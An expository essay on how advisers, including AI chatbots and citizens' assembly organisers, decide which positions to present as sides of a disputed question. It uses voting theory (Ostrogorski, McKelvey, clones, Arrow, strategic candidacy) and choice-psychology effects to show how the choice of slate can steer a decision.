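# Deciding Which Positions Count as Sides When AI Advice Must Be Balanced

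## What balanced advice is and why it needs a list of positions

Balanced advice sets out several answers to a disputed question and treats them all by the same rule. Governments try to give it in the leaflets they send voters before a referendum, broadcasters in election debates, and organisers of citizens' assemblies in the weekend sessions they plan. Developers of AI systems now write neutrality rules for the same purpose, because people ask chatbots political questions.

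An adviser who wants to be balanced needs a list of positions to balance. For example, a city might have to decide what to do about traffic in its centre. Some residents want to keep access as it is, some want the city to charge drivers who enter, and some want it to close the centre to cars. Each of these is a position, meaning an answer to the question that someone could hold or vote for. A position becomes a side when an adviser includes it in a balanced presentation, and the full list of positions the adviser presents is the slate. Balance is a rule for treating the positions on the slate, which might be to give them equal space, equally good arguments, or space in proportion to their support. These rules can give different results. If few residents want to close the centre, closure gets a third of the page under equal space but only a few lines if space depends on support.

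Neither adviser has a reason so far to think that three is the right number. A fourth resident would accept a charge if people who live in the centre were exempt. A fifth wants better buses before any restriction on cars. A sixth wants each district to decide instead of the city. A charge also needs a rate and hours of operation. Three possible rates, two sets of hours and the choice of whether to exempt residents of the centre make twelve different charges, and someone could prefer any one of them to the other eleven. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make the general point in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that most policy problems are open-ended, with no limit on the possible solutions. An adviser with one page to fill can't include every position, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

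### Mini-publics and why they need briefing

Much of the practical thinking about balance comes from people who run mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, the political scientist James Fishkin explains why anyone should listen to such a group when experts are available. Experts can estimate what a policy will do, but they have no special standing to say whether the result is worth giving up other things people value. The public has that standing but little reason to study the details, since one person's vote or opinion hardly ever changes the outcome. A mini-public is meant to show what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

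In the deliberative poll, Fishkin's own format, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing materials and time to question experts, and then survey them again. According to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*, members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends and then reach conclusions together. Participants in both formats depend heavily on what the organisers present to them.

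One citizens' assembly took up a question close to the traffic example. In September and October 2019, 53 people from Cambridge and the area around it spent two weekends on the region's congestion, air quality and public transport. Involve, the British charity that ran the assembly, reports that the recruiters sent invitations to 10,000 addresses and picked members at random from those who replied, so as to match the local population on age, gender, ethnicity and the like. The members considered seven main measures, which Involve defines briefly:

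- closing certain lanes, roads or zones to cars
- restricting or removing parking
- a clean air zone, which charges the most polluting vehicles but not cars
- a pollution charge, which extends the clean air zone to the most polluting cars
- a flexible charge for driving when roads are congested
- a levy on businesses for their parking spaces
- higher charges for council-operated parking

Keeping access as it is was also an option, called "no intervention". The seven do not include exempting residents or leaving the decision to each district.

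### Three choices behind a balanced answer

Any balanced answer involves three separate choices: how to word the question, which positions to include, and how much space and care to give each. These choices are easy to confuse because a reader of the finished briefing sees only their combined result.

The wording of the question comes first. The Cambridge members had to say how to reduce congestion, improve air quality and provide better public transport. A transport authority can reasonably ask that, but the question presupposes that congestion should fall, so a resident who likes the present arrangements can only answer by rejecting the premise. Wording can also determine how many answers are possible. Fishkin mentions two national deliberative polls about nuclear power. The South Korean poll, in 2017, was about whether to continue building two half-finished reactors, so the possible answers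 were yes and no. The Japanese poll, in 2012, was about which of several energy plans to adopt, each with a different mix of sources and one with no nuclear power.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "remit" for the prompt that sets the scope of such a decision. It ranks arrangements by how much power an authority hands over to the public. In the weakest arrangement that involves the public at all, the authority picks the remit itself. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, part of a guide for organisers, recommends a clear task tied to a defined public problem and phrased as a neutral question in plain language. "What should the city do about traffic in its centre?" meets these criteria, and an adviser could pair it with a list of three positions, six or twenty.

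The slate therefore has to be chosen separately from the question's wording, even though it often changes with that wording. The Cambridge assembly held several votes. The first asked for the best way to reduce congestion and create road space, and Involve's *Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly* (2019) lists five measures on that ballot, plus no intervention. The ballot left out the clean air zone and higher parking charges, presumably because the organisers did not expect either to free much road space. The fifth vote asked about congestion, air quality and public transport together, and Involve's *Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly on Congestion, Air Quality and Public Transport* lists all seven measures on that ballot, plus no intervention. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a review of assemblies on climate policy, also treats the overarching question and the policy options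 that members see as separate design issues.

Balance usually means fair treatment of the positions already on a list. Fishkin counts briefing materials as balanced when they give the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against "specified proposals", so someone must specify the proposals first. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Citizens Assembly* (2019) outlines an assembly in which campaigners "from each side" present their arguments and answer questions. Involve's *Myth*, a reply to the charge that those in power rig the agenda, points to an advisory group of experts "from all sides of the debate". None of these rules sets the number of sides, so an organiser could follow them all with two sides or with ten.

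The most explicit exception is *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005), which lists balance and comprehensiveness as separate requirements of good deliberation. Balance means that arguments meet contrary arguments. Comprehensiveness means that every point of view held by a significant portion of the population receives attention, which is a rule about the slate. The paper describes a less demanding standard for how organisers prepare a deliberative poll, in which the briefing materials cover policy proposals "prominent in elite-level discussions". The two standards will often select the same positions, but they differ when many residents want something that no politician or campaign group has proposed. If "buses first" were such a position, comprehensiveness would require including it, but the briefing would leave it out.

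Fishkin also wants an advisory board with different points of view to vet both the proposals and the briefing. This helps, but whoever appoints the board must already have some idea of which points of view there are. A board of drivers' associations, shopkeepers and cycling groups would probably notice if the proposals left out cycle lanes, but it might not notice if they left out the position that each district should decide for itself.

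An adviser also cannot avoid choosing a list of positions by aiming for the middle. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are political positions too. It concludes that developers can approximate neutrality but not reach it. Charging drivers looks like a compromise between open access and closure, but it has its own supporters and opponents, and some opponents would rather see the centre closed to everybody than open to those who can pay. It also looks like the middle only because open access and closure are the positions listed on either side of it.

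Political scientists recognised that the choice of positions matters long before AI gave advice. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) argued that political opponents, unlike college debaters, rarely agree on the issues beforehand, because there is power in defining them: "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." He offered this as a way of looking at politics and acknowledged that such a view cannot be proved. "Supreme" may well be too strong. But if he is even partly right, a rule of equal treatment leaves open who chooses the sides, how that choice can affect the result even when every side is treated equally, and which methods of choosing are better than relying on the judgement of whoever writes the briefing.

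### When the adviser is an AI system

Organisers of mini-publics have reason to be interested in AI advisers because, as Fishkin concedes, no briefing can anticipate every question and concern that members will have, and a panel of experts has time for only a few. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that an AI system could talk with each participant before the group meets, helping them learn about the topic and the proposals, test their assumptions and put their own views into words. During the meetings it could serve as an "expert on tap". The paper describes two ways to supply such an expert with facts. The organisers can give it balanced information that they have vetted beforehand, or it can search the web as questions come in. This choice matters a good deal for the list of positions, because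 with vetted material people settle the list in advance and can argue about it, whereas a system that searches live assembles a list while it answers.

Residents who aren't in an assembly might want the same service. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) asked 72 people what information they would like from a civic AI tool. The most common request was for information about local issues, which 23 people wanted, and 15 wanted accurate or well-sourced information. Ten raised concerns about AI or set conditions for its use.

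A voter can also ask a chatbot for advice instead of using a voting advice application, an online questionnaire that compares a user's policy preferences with the parties' positions and suggests a match. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is one example. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, see two advantages in the chatbot. First, it is already inside apps that millions of people use, whereas the questionnaires mostly reach young, educated people with a strong interest in politics, who need the help least. Second, a chatbot's users can name the issues that matter to them, while a questionnaire's makers choose the issues beforehand. Their experiment did not test the second advantage, because they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the preferences of 6,022 German voters on three issues fixed by an existing survey, namely taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change.

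An election ballot lists the parties, but no such list exists for the traffic question, so a chatbot may choose a new set of positions for every person who asks. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how the city could cut traffic without driving customers away, and a parent asks whether the city should close the centre to cars. The chatbot might offer the shopkeeper better buses, exemptions for deliveries and a charge outside shopping hours, and give the parent a case for closure and a case against. Each answer could treat its own positions fairly, but the two residents, who will vote on the same policy, would have seen different sides without being able to tell that they had.

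An AI model's advice is also harder to check than a printed briefing, which critics can read before the members do. Atkinson and Saproza point out that the makers of voting advice applications nearly always publish how they match voters with parties, whereas nobody can say with certainty why a language model recommended a particular party. It is presumably just as hard to say why a model left out a position.

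### Fixed lists and open questions

Some methods for learning what a public wants begin with a list of options, while others let people answer in their own words. Revel and Pénigaud sort methods by this feature and by whether people have had a chance to reflect. An ordinary opinion poll collects quick reactions to fixed options. A deliberative poll adds information and discussion, but participants still debate and choose from a limited set of options that the organisers defined beforehand. If a ballot likewise offers only open access, a charge and closure, a resident who wants better buses first must tick an option she does not quite believe in or leave the form blank. Either way, the count will not record her position, however carefully the organisers balanced the accompanying leaflet.

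On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has used to gather views on regulating Uber, she could write her own short statement, "improve the buses first." Other participants would agree, disagree or pass, and the software would group people by how they voted and pick out statements with broad support. Participants on Remesh, which the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, also write opinions and vote on one another's. Newer methods use language models to read longer free text and draft statements on behalf of a group.

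Open questions let participants raise positions that no organiser thought of. Selection is still necessary, because nobody can read and weigh several thousand statements. Somebody also has to word the opening question and design the procedure that determines which statements other participants see and which reach the final summary. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this about the Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system that drafts many candidate statements for a group and picks a winner by predicting how each member would rank them. They write that even if the rankings are combined fairly, people may feel that the candidate statements do not represent them well.

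Citizens' assemblies mix the two approaches. DemocracyNext's *During the assembly* has members both generate ideas and weigh the choices before them. It advises organisers to ask members what information is missing and to bring in more speakers to provide it. Involve's *Generative learning* expects members to select at least some of the evidence or witnesses. In Cambridge, the organisers put out a "solutions basket" for members' ideas on the first weekend, and on the second the members added proposals to a list of supporting measures, which the organisers had described as measures that might have no significant effect on traffic by themselves. Members ranked these in a separate vote, so a member's own idea could rank highly but was never on the same ballot as closing roads to cars.

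## How issues with many dimensions are reduced to a few sides

A dimension of an issue is a question on which positions can differ. For city traffic, the dimensions include whether to charge drivers, whether to close some streets to cars, and whether to remove parking spaces. A resident who says "charge drivers" has answered only the first question. A full position is a combination of answers, one for each dimension.

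An issue with *d* yes-or-no sub-questions has 2^*d* possible positions, because each new sub-question doubles the number. Three sub-questions give eight positions and ten give 1,024. A two-sided briefing on three sub-questions shows two of the eight, often yes to everything and no to everything. Each side is a bundle of answers to separate questions, and a voter has to accept or reject the bundle as a whole.

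Offering only two bundles can do harm even if voters who hold one of the other six positions pick whichever bundle is closer to their own, because a bundle can win that vote and still lose a separate vote on each of its parts.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Suppose side X wants a charge, street closures and the removal of parking spaces, and side Y wants none of them. Each of five voters supports the side they agree with on more of these three measures.

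| Voter | Charge drivers? | Close streets? | Remove parking? | Side supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | X |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | X |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | X |
| 4 | No | No | No | Y |
| 5 | No | No | No | Y |
| Result | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

X wins even though a majority opposes each of its three measures. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* presents it with three groups of 20% of the voters each and a fourth of 40%, the same proportions as in the table. Nobody in the table holds position X, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each hold a position that the two-sided presentation left out. A leaflet could give X and Y equal space and equally good arguments without changing the result.

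The example assumes that voters care equally about the three sub-questions. If voter 1 cared more about keeping parking than about the other two together, she would switch to Y, and Y would win. A complete reversal, in which the winner loses on every issue, is also unlikely. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, it can't happen with two issues, and with three its probability in a large electorate is always below 2%. But this estimate doesn't include partial reversals. If voter 5 supported the charge but changed no other view, the charge would have a majority, and X would still win even though majorities opposed its other two measures.

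The obvious remedy is to vote on each sub-question separately. This works for the five voters in the table, but if voters 4 and 5 stay home, each measure passes 2 to 1 and the city adopts all three, a combination none of the remaining voters wanted. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker study how separate results combine. One of their examples is the 1988 American elections, when voters chose a Republican president and Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress. Separate votes are especially awkward when a voter's answer to one question depends on the outcome of another. For example, a resident might want to close streets only if the parking spaces stayed.

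### How a new dimension can change the winner

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that politicians deliberately exploit the number of dimensions. In his view, those who keep losing on one dimension have a reason to introduce another, because it can split the majority that has been beating them. His main historical case is the United States, where he thought the opponents of the dominant Democrats eventually won by making slavery a national issue, which divided the party's northern and southern supporters.

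The same thing could happen with traffic. Suppose 100 residents compare three options only by how far each restricts cars. Open access is the first choice of 35 residents, a charge is the first choice of 35, and closure is the first choice of 30. The charge is in the middle, so it beats open access 65 to 35 and closure 70 to 30. A campaigner for open access can't win on this dimension, but he can point out that a charge lets in people who can afford it and keeps out those who can't. If this persuades 20 supporters of closure that open access would be fairer than a charge, open access beats the charge 55 to 45, although no resident's first choice has changed.

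However, open access may still lose to closure. If everyone who favors the charge prefers closure to open access, closure beats open access 65 to 35, while the charge still beats closure. Majorities then prefer open access to the charge, the charge to closure, and closure to open access. This is called a majority cycle, and whoever decides which pair is voted on last can determine the outcome.

Riker concluded that the result of a vote often can't be read as the will of the people. Gerry Mackie and others have replied that voting cycles are rare in practice. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates this case, but he also thinks cycles are less of a problem for direct democracy than for the limited role Riker gave to ordinary citizens.

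### McKelvey's theorem

The five voters in the earlier table also produce a cycle. They vote 3 to 2 for all three measures over no change. If someone then proposes dropping the measures one at a time, first the removal of parking, then the closures, then the charge, each proposal passes 3 to 2 and the city is back where it began. A chair who chooses which measure to drop next and when to stop can reach any of the eight positions in at most three votes.

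McKelvey (1976) proved a much more general result in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. In his model, each policy is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as a level of charge combined with a budget for buses. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies nearer to it. A setter proposes policies one at a time, and each goes to a majority vote against the winner of the previous vote. If no policy is unbeaten, the setter can lead the voters from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting policy. McKelvey (1979) extended the result beyond preferences based on simple distance in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*.

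The number of dimensions matters because it affects whether any policy is unbeaten. On a single dimension, if there is an odd number of voters and each voter's support falls off in both directions from their ideal point, the median voter's favourite beats every other policy. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that in two dimensions, a policy is unbeaten only if one voter's ideal point is at that policy and the other voters' ideal points form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A small change in one voter's views usually breaks this symmetry.

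Miller uses a construction called the yolk to show how the setter gets so far. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Unless the special symmetry holds, every policy loses to some policy further from the centre of the yolk, so a setter can keep moving outwards, one majority vote at a time. Palfrey points out in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his colleague, that the proof gives a method for doing this.

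Real assemblies seldom give anyone that much power. Each vote can move the policy outwards by at most twice the yolk's radius, so if the yolk is small the setter needs a long series of proposals that jump back and forth across the space. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what else the setter needs:

- full knowledge of the voters' preferences
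- voters who will back a proposal that they only barely prefer
- voters who never vote against their immediate preference to get a better result later
- freedom over the order of voting
- freedom over the number of proposals and how much they differ

British and American parliamentary procedure normally removes the fourth of these advantages by putting the remaining proposal against the status quo in the final vote. The setter can then get only a policy that beats the status quo directly. For the five traffic voters, the outcome can only be the full package of three measures or no change, because no change beats the other six positions.

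Majority rule can also be stable when voters are uncertain. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, study voters who are unsure what they want or what a proposal means, or who are biased towards the status quo. Such voters support changes only in a limited range of directions. If that range is narrow enough for every voter, there is some policy that no majority would vote to replace, however many dimensions there are.

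McKelvey's theorem is therefore weak evidence that the chair of a real assembly can get whatever she wants, and it applies even less directly to an adviser who writes one leaflet and controls no votes. But it undermines the otherwise attractive rule of putting the policy that beats all the others at the centre of a slate and arranging the sides around it, because in two or more dimensions there is usually no such policy.

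An assembly can still reach a stable result by voting on one dimension at a time, but Miller notes that the result depends on how the dimensions are defined. Suppose three councillors have to set budgets for buses and cycle lanes. The first wants to spend nothing on either, the second wants £4 million for buses and nothing for cycle lanes, and the third wants the reverse. They could use either of two procedures, both of which treat the councillors alike. If they vote on each budget separately, the median is zero both times and the city spends nothing. If they vote on the total and then on how to divide it, the median total is £4 million and the median division is equal, so buses and cycle lanes get £2 million each.

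### Whether opinions line up on one axis

These problems would matter less if you could predict someone's views on closures and parking from their view on a charge. Many political commentators assume something like this when they place everybody on a line from liberal to conservative. The usual method is to calculate an ideology score from a person's answers to many policy questions.

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that researchers misread scores that average a person's positions across issues. Imagine one American who wants much higher taxes on the rich and an end to nearly all immigration, and another who is content with current policy on both. Averaging puts both in the middle, because the first person's strong liberal and conservative views cancel out. Broockman concludes that the score measures how consistently someone takes liberal or conservative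 positions, not whether those positions are moderate. Legislators look more extreme than the public on such scores, but he finds them about as moderate as citizens when he compares the two issue by issue.

In *The real extremists are American voters not politicians*, his summary in Good Authority, he reports that about 40% of Americans seem to hold more liberal positions on tax than most elected Democrats, and that much of the public would like more conservative policies on immigration and abortion than most elected Republicans would endorse. A slate with a liberal, a conservative and a moderate side could easily include nothing close to what the first American in the example wants, even though her score is perfectly moderate.

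Other political scientists think the middle is less of an illusion. In research described by LSE (2022), Seth Hill, Jeffrey Lewis and others asked whether many people with mixed answers simply have informed views between the two parties. In their model, a liberal-conservative line summarises the views of about three quarters of voters fairly well, and many of those voters fall near the middle. But the model relies on yes-or-no questions, so it infers centrist views without observing anybody choose a centrist policy. The line also fails to summarise the answers of about a quarter of voters. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but an adviser would need a good reason to assume that all of them did.

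### The case for two sides

Two sides are easy to explain and compare. An adviser with one page can give each side half of it, but eight positions would get an eighth of a page each, which is hardly enough to say what a charge would cost. People who read eight short cases may also remember none of them.

Many decisions also end in a yes-or-no vote. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that, apart from ties, a single majority and a single minority are guaranteed only when voters face one issue with two options. With more issues or options, there can be several majorities made up of different people. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter mainly needs to know what will happen under each result, and a long account of policies she can't vote for may get in the way.

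Another reason to reduce issues to a few sides is that parties have already bundled them and will govern according to their bundles. These bundles may even serve people with mixed views. The Context's *Issue representation* cites Ahler and Broockman (2018), who found that in most American districts, a representative who votes the party line best represents constituents' unusual mixtures of preferences. However, this finding concerns legislators' votes and does not show that voters learn enough from hearing only the parties' positions.

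The case for reducing an issue to two sides is strongest once a two-option ballot has been set. Even then, the adviser can explain how each side answers each sub-question, so that voter 1 learns that side X would remove her parking space. The case is much weaker while an assembly can still recommend any combination of measures. The Cambridge organisers had no yes-or-no ballot to prepare for, so they could put seven measures to the members.

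### Whether discussion can produce a shared dimension

An assembly might not need an adviser to simplify the issue if its members come to agree on a single dimension by talking. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this by looking for single-peaked preferences in data from deliberative polls. A person's preferences are single-peaked on a given left-to-right order of the options if she has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same order, majority cycles are impossible and, with an odd number of voters, the median person's favourite wins.

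List and colleagues measured how close a group comes to this by the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same order. In the earlier traffic example, everyone's ranking fitted the order "open access, charge, closure" at first, so the share was 1. After the campaigner raised fairness, 20 of the 100 residents ranked the charge last. Their rankings don't fit any order with the charge in the middle, and no other order fits more people, so the share fell to 0.8. With three options and no ties, the share can't fall below two thirds, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

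The researchers describe how discussion could raise the share, using energy as an example. Participants first notice that keeping costs low conflicts with limiting environmental damage. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, which gives them a common order. Finally, each person picks a favourite based on how much they care about each consideration, and ranks the other sources by their distance from it in that order. They can still disagree as much as before about which source is best.

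Participants in nine deliberative polls ranked the options on thirteen issues before and after the event. The average share rose by 0.101. The increase came entirely from the ten issues with low or moderate public attention, where it averaged 0.134. On the three prominent issues, which were Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut, the share fell slightly on average. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on how far the towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, where the four options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer.

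Ingham doubts that there is solid evidence for such an effect. The data do have limits, because List and colleagues could only roughly estimate the statistical uncertainty and most of the polls had no comparison group. But the share rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more facts at the end, compared with 0.052 among those who knew fewer. That fits the idea that learning helped and makes it less likely that people merely copied the rankings of politicians they trusted.

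The Australian poll shows why it also matters which dimension people come to share. In 1999 the country held a referendum on replacing the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. The pollsters asked participants to rank this proposal, a directly elected president and the status quo. Before the event, direct election was in the middle of the best-fitting order and beat both alternatives. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and beat both. The new order runs from the most to the least direct public say in choosing the head of state, though participants may have had something else in mind. Among people who did not take part, the middle option and the winner stayed the same. The event seems to have changed which option looked like the compromise, even though the share of participants who fitted the best order fell from 0.828 to 0.776.

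So discussion can reduce the risk of cycles, at least on less prominent issues, but it doesn't remove the adviser's influence over how people compare the options. The organisers still supply the briefing materials and the experts, and their influence is probably greatest on little-known issues, where the share rose most and participants arrive with the fewest ideas. Even trying to choose an impartial panel can introduce a dimension. According to Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please*, Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for a deliberative poll on democratic reform, which made left versus right the dimension to balance.

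List and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the small-group discussions and how much from the sessions with experts. An organiser could find out more by randomly assigning groups different briefings on the same traffic policies, one comparing them by cost and pollution and the other by who pays and who decides. If the groups ended up ordering the policies differently, with different ones in the middle, the dimension would have come from the briefing.

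## How the list of positions can steer a decision when every position is treated equally

The result of a vote depends on what people prefer, the voting rule and the list of positions they can vote for. If two lists would lead the same people to different decisions, an adviser can choose the list that leads to the decision she wants and still give every position on it equal space and equally good arguments.

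*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies a similar problem, in which candidates who cannot win an election change its result by entering or leaving the race. The paper describes a voting procedure as a function *V*(*S*, *P*) that gives the winner when *S* is the set of candidates who stand and *P* is everybody's preferences. If we read *S* as a list of positions, an adviser can steer the decision whenever *V*(*S*, *P*) differs from *V*(*T*, *P*) for two lists *S* and *T* that she could plausibly present. The decision then changes even though everybody's preferences stay the same.

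### A vote among 100 residents

Suppose 100 residents have to choose between keeping access to the city centre as it is, charging drivers, and closing the centre to cars. They rank the three positions as follows:

- 40 residents: keep, charge, close
- 35 residents: close, charge, keep
- 25 residents: charge, close, keep

Under plurality voting, each resident has one vote, and the position with the most votes wins. The adviser has four slates with at least two positions.

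| Slate | Keep | Charge | Close | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep, charge, close | 40 | 25 | 35 | Keep |
| Keep, charge | 40 | 60 | – | Charge |
| Keep, close | 40 | – | 60 | Close |
| Charge, close | – | 65 | 35 | Charge |

The adviser can get any of the three results by choosing which positions to list. She could write a leaflet for each list that treats every position on it equally, and a critic who checked only for equal treatment would find nothing wrong with any of the leaflets.

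The voting rule matters too, since three ordinary rules give three different winners with the same residents and positions. The charge comes last when all three positions are on the slate, yet it beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Voting theorists call such a position the Condorcet winner, and a rule that compares positions in pairs would choose it. In the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting, residents rank the positions. The counters remove the position with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes to each resident's next choice. Here they remove the charge first, its 25 votes pass to closure, and closure wins 60 to 40.

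These counts assume that people can vote only for what is on the slate. That fits an adviser who also drafts the ballot, or an assembly that votes on the options in its briefing, but many advisers don't control the ballot. If all three positions are on the ballot but the briefing leaves out the charge, the omission affects only residents who overlook the charge or conclude that it isn't a serious proposal. Even a small number of them can change the result. If 6 of the charge's 25 supporters vote for closure instead, closure beats keeping access by 41 to 40.

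### Omission, clones and extreme positions

The adviser's simplest method is to leave out a position. If she wants closure, she leaves out the charge, so that its supporters will back closure over the present arrangements. She can defend this because "keep" and "close" seem to cover both sides, one against restricting cars and one for it, with no obvious gap for a reader to notice. Bundling several questions into two sides has the same effect, because it leaves out every position that combines answers from both.

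An adviser can also steer a decision by adding positions. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) describes an example from an election for class treasurer. When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he and a girl called Michelle were the nominees. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without the extra nomination.

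Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anybody else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the group wins or whether any given candidate outside it wins. Plurality voting fails this test. If the traffic slate has only "keep" and "charge", the charge wins 60 to 40. An adviser who lists a £5 charge and a £6 charge as separate positions could split the 60 votes 30 to 30, and keeping access would win with 40. She might present the extra position as a favour to people who want a charge.

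Under the Borda rule, by contrast, a clone can help the original. Each position gets one point for every position that a voter ranks below it. With the three traffic positions, the charge wins with 125 points, ahead of closure with 95 and keeping access with 80. Suppose the adviser adds a second closure plan, identical except for uglier barriers, which every resident ranks just below the first. Closure gains a point from every resident, while the charge gains points only from the 65 residents who rank it above closure. Closure now wins with 195 points, ahead of the charge with 190, keeping access with 120 and the added plan with 95, even though no resident would choose the added plan.

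An adviser who wants to keep access can instead add an extreme position to the list. If the only options are "keep" and "charge", the charge wins with 60 votes. If she adds closure, 35 of those votes go to it, and keeping access wins with 40. She therefore has a reason to include the position of the residents who disagree with her most, and including it will look like a commitment to hearing every point of view.

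The charge and closure count as clones here because none of the 100 residents ranks keeping access between them. Tideman's definition depends only on how people rank the positions. If some supporters of closure decided that a charge was unfair to people who can't afford it and ranked it last, the two would stop being clones even though neither policy had changed. An editor who looks for duplicates by comparing how positions are worded could therefore miss a pair that splits the vote.

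### Why a different voting rule does not remove the problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow formulated a condition he called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which would rule out much of this. It requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Plurality voting violates the condition in the traffic example. When closure is added to the list, the charge goes from 20 votes ahead of keeping access to 15 votes behind, even though nobody has changed their opinion of how those two compare.

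Arrow proved in 1951 that if people may rank three or more options in any way, a method that produces a consistent group ranking can meet the condition and respect unanimous preferences only by always following one particular person's ranking.

Arrow's theorem concerns ranking a fixed list of options. A theorem by Dutta and colleagues is more relevant to the adviser because it allows the list to change. They call a procedure candidate stable if the withdrawal of one losing candidate from the full list never changes the winner. They also require unanimity, meaning that a candidate wins if every voter likes her best among those standing. They prove that with three or more possible candidates, only a dictatorial procedure can have both properties.

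The proof cannot apply Arrow's theorem directly, because some procedures with both properties don't correspond to any group ranking. It starts with narrow classes of cases in which all voters have the same three candidates at the top, in any order, and each voter's ranking of the rest is fixed. Within each class the choices do correspond to a group ranking, so Arrow's theorem implies a dictator. The proof then links the classes by removing candidates one at a time, and shows that the dictator is the same person in all of them. *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, by Eraslan and McLennan, extends the framework to voters who rank some candidates equally and to procedures with several winners, as when an assembly may recommend more than one measure.

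Applied to positions, the theorem means that under any reasonable voting rule, deleting a losing position changes the decision for some sets of preferences, though not necessarily often. If the 100 residents use pairwise majority voting, the charge still wins if an adviser deletes either closure or keeping access. She can change the result only by deleting the charge itself, which is much more conspicuous.

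Dasgupta and Maskin strengthen the case for pairwise majority voting by showing that it is the only rule that combines independence of irrelevant alternatives with several other requirements, including that it treats voters alike and that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because pairwise majority voting does not always produce a winner. When majorities form a cycle, as they did after the campaigner raised fairness, an adviser can choose which of the three positions wins by choosing which one to delete. McKelvey's theorem suggests that this vulnerability is common when an issue has several dimensions.

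### How a slate can change judgements before the vote

So far the residents' preferences have stayed the same while the slate changed. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found that the options on a list can also affect how much people like each one.

Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). An option tends to become more popular when adding a more extreme alternative puts it in the middle. One explanation is that people look for a choice they can justify, and a middle option is easy to defend because it avoids the worst drawback of either extreme.

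The compromise effect works against the vote-splitting in the traffic example. Adding closure takes 35 votes away from the charge, but it may also make the charge look moderate. If 6 supporters of keeping access and 6 supporters of closure moved to the charge, the charge would win with 37 votes, against 34 for keeping access and 29 for closure. If only 4 from each side moved, keeping access would still win, with 36 votes to the charge's 33. So adding the same position can help or harm the one next to it, and an adviser can't tell which without knowing how strong the compromise effect is among the people she advises.

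The decoy effect, or attraction effect, occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals, but not clearly worse than the other, draws people towards the rival that beats it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). Suppose a charge would cost the city £2 million to set up and cut traffic by 15%, while closure would cost £6 million and cut it by 30%. An adviser then adds a second kind of charge, which would cost £3 million and cut traffic by 12%. It is worse than the first charge in both respects, but cheaper than closure. Hardly anybody will choose it, but the experiments suggest that it should draw people towards the first charge. Fixed preferences can't explain this gain, because if people ranked the original options as before, a new option could take first choices away from the first charge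 but couldn't add any.

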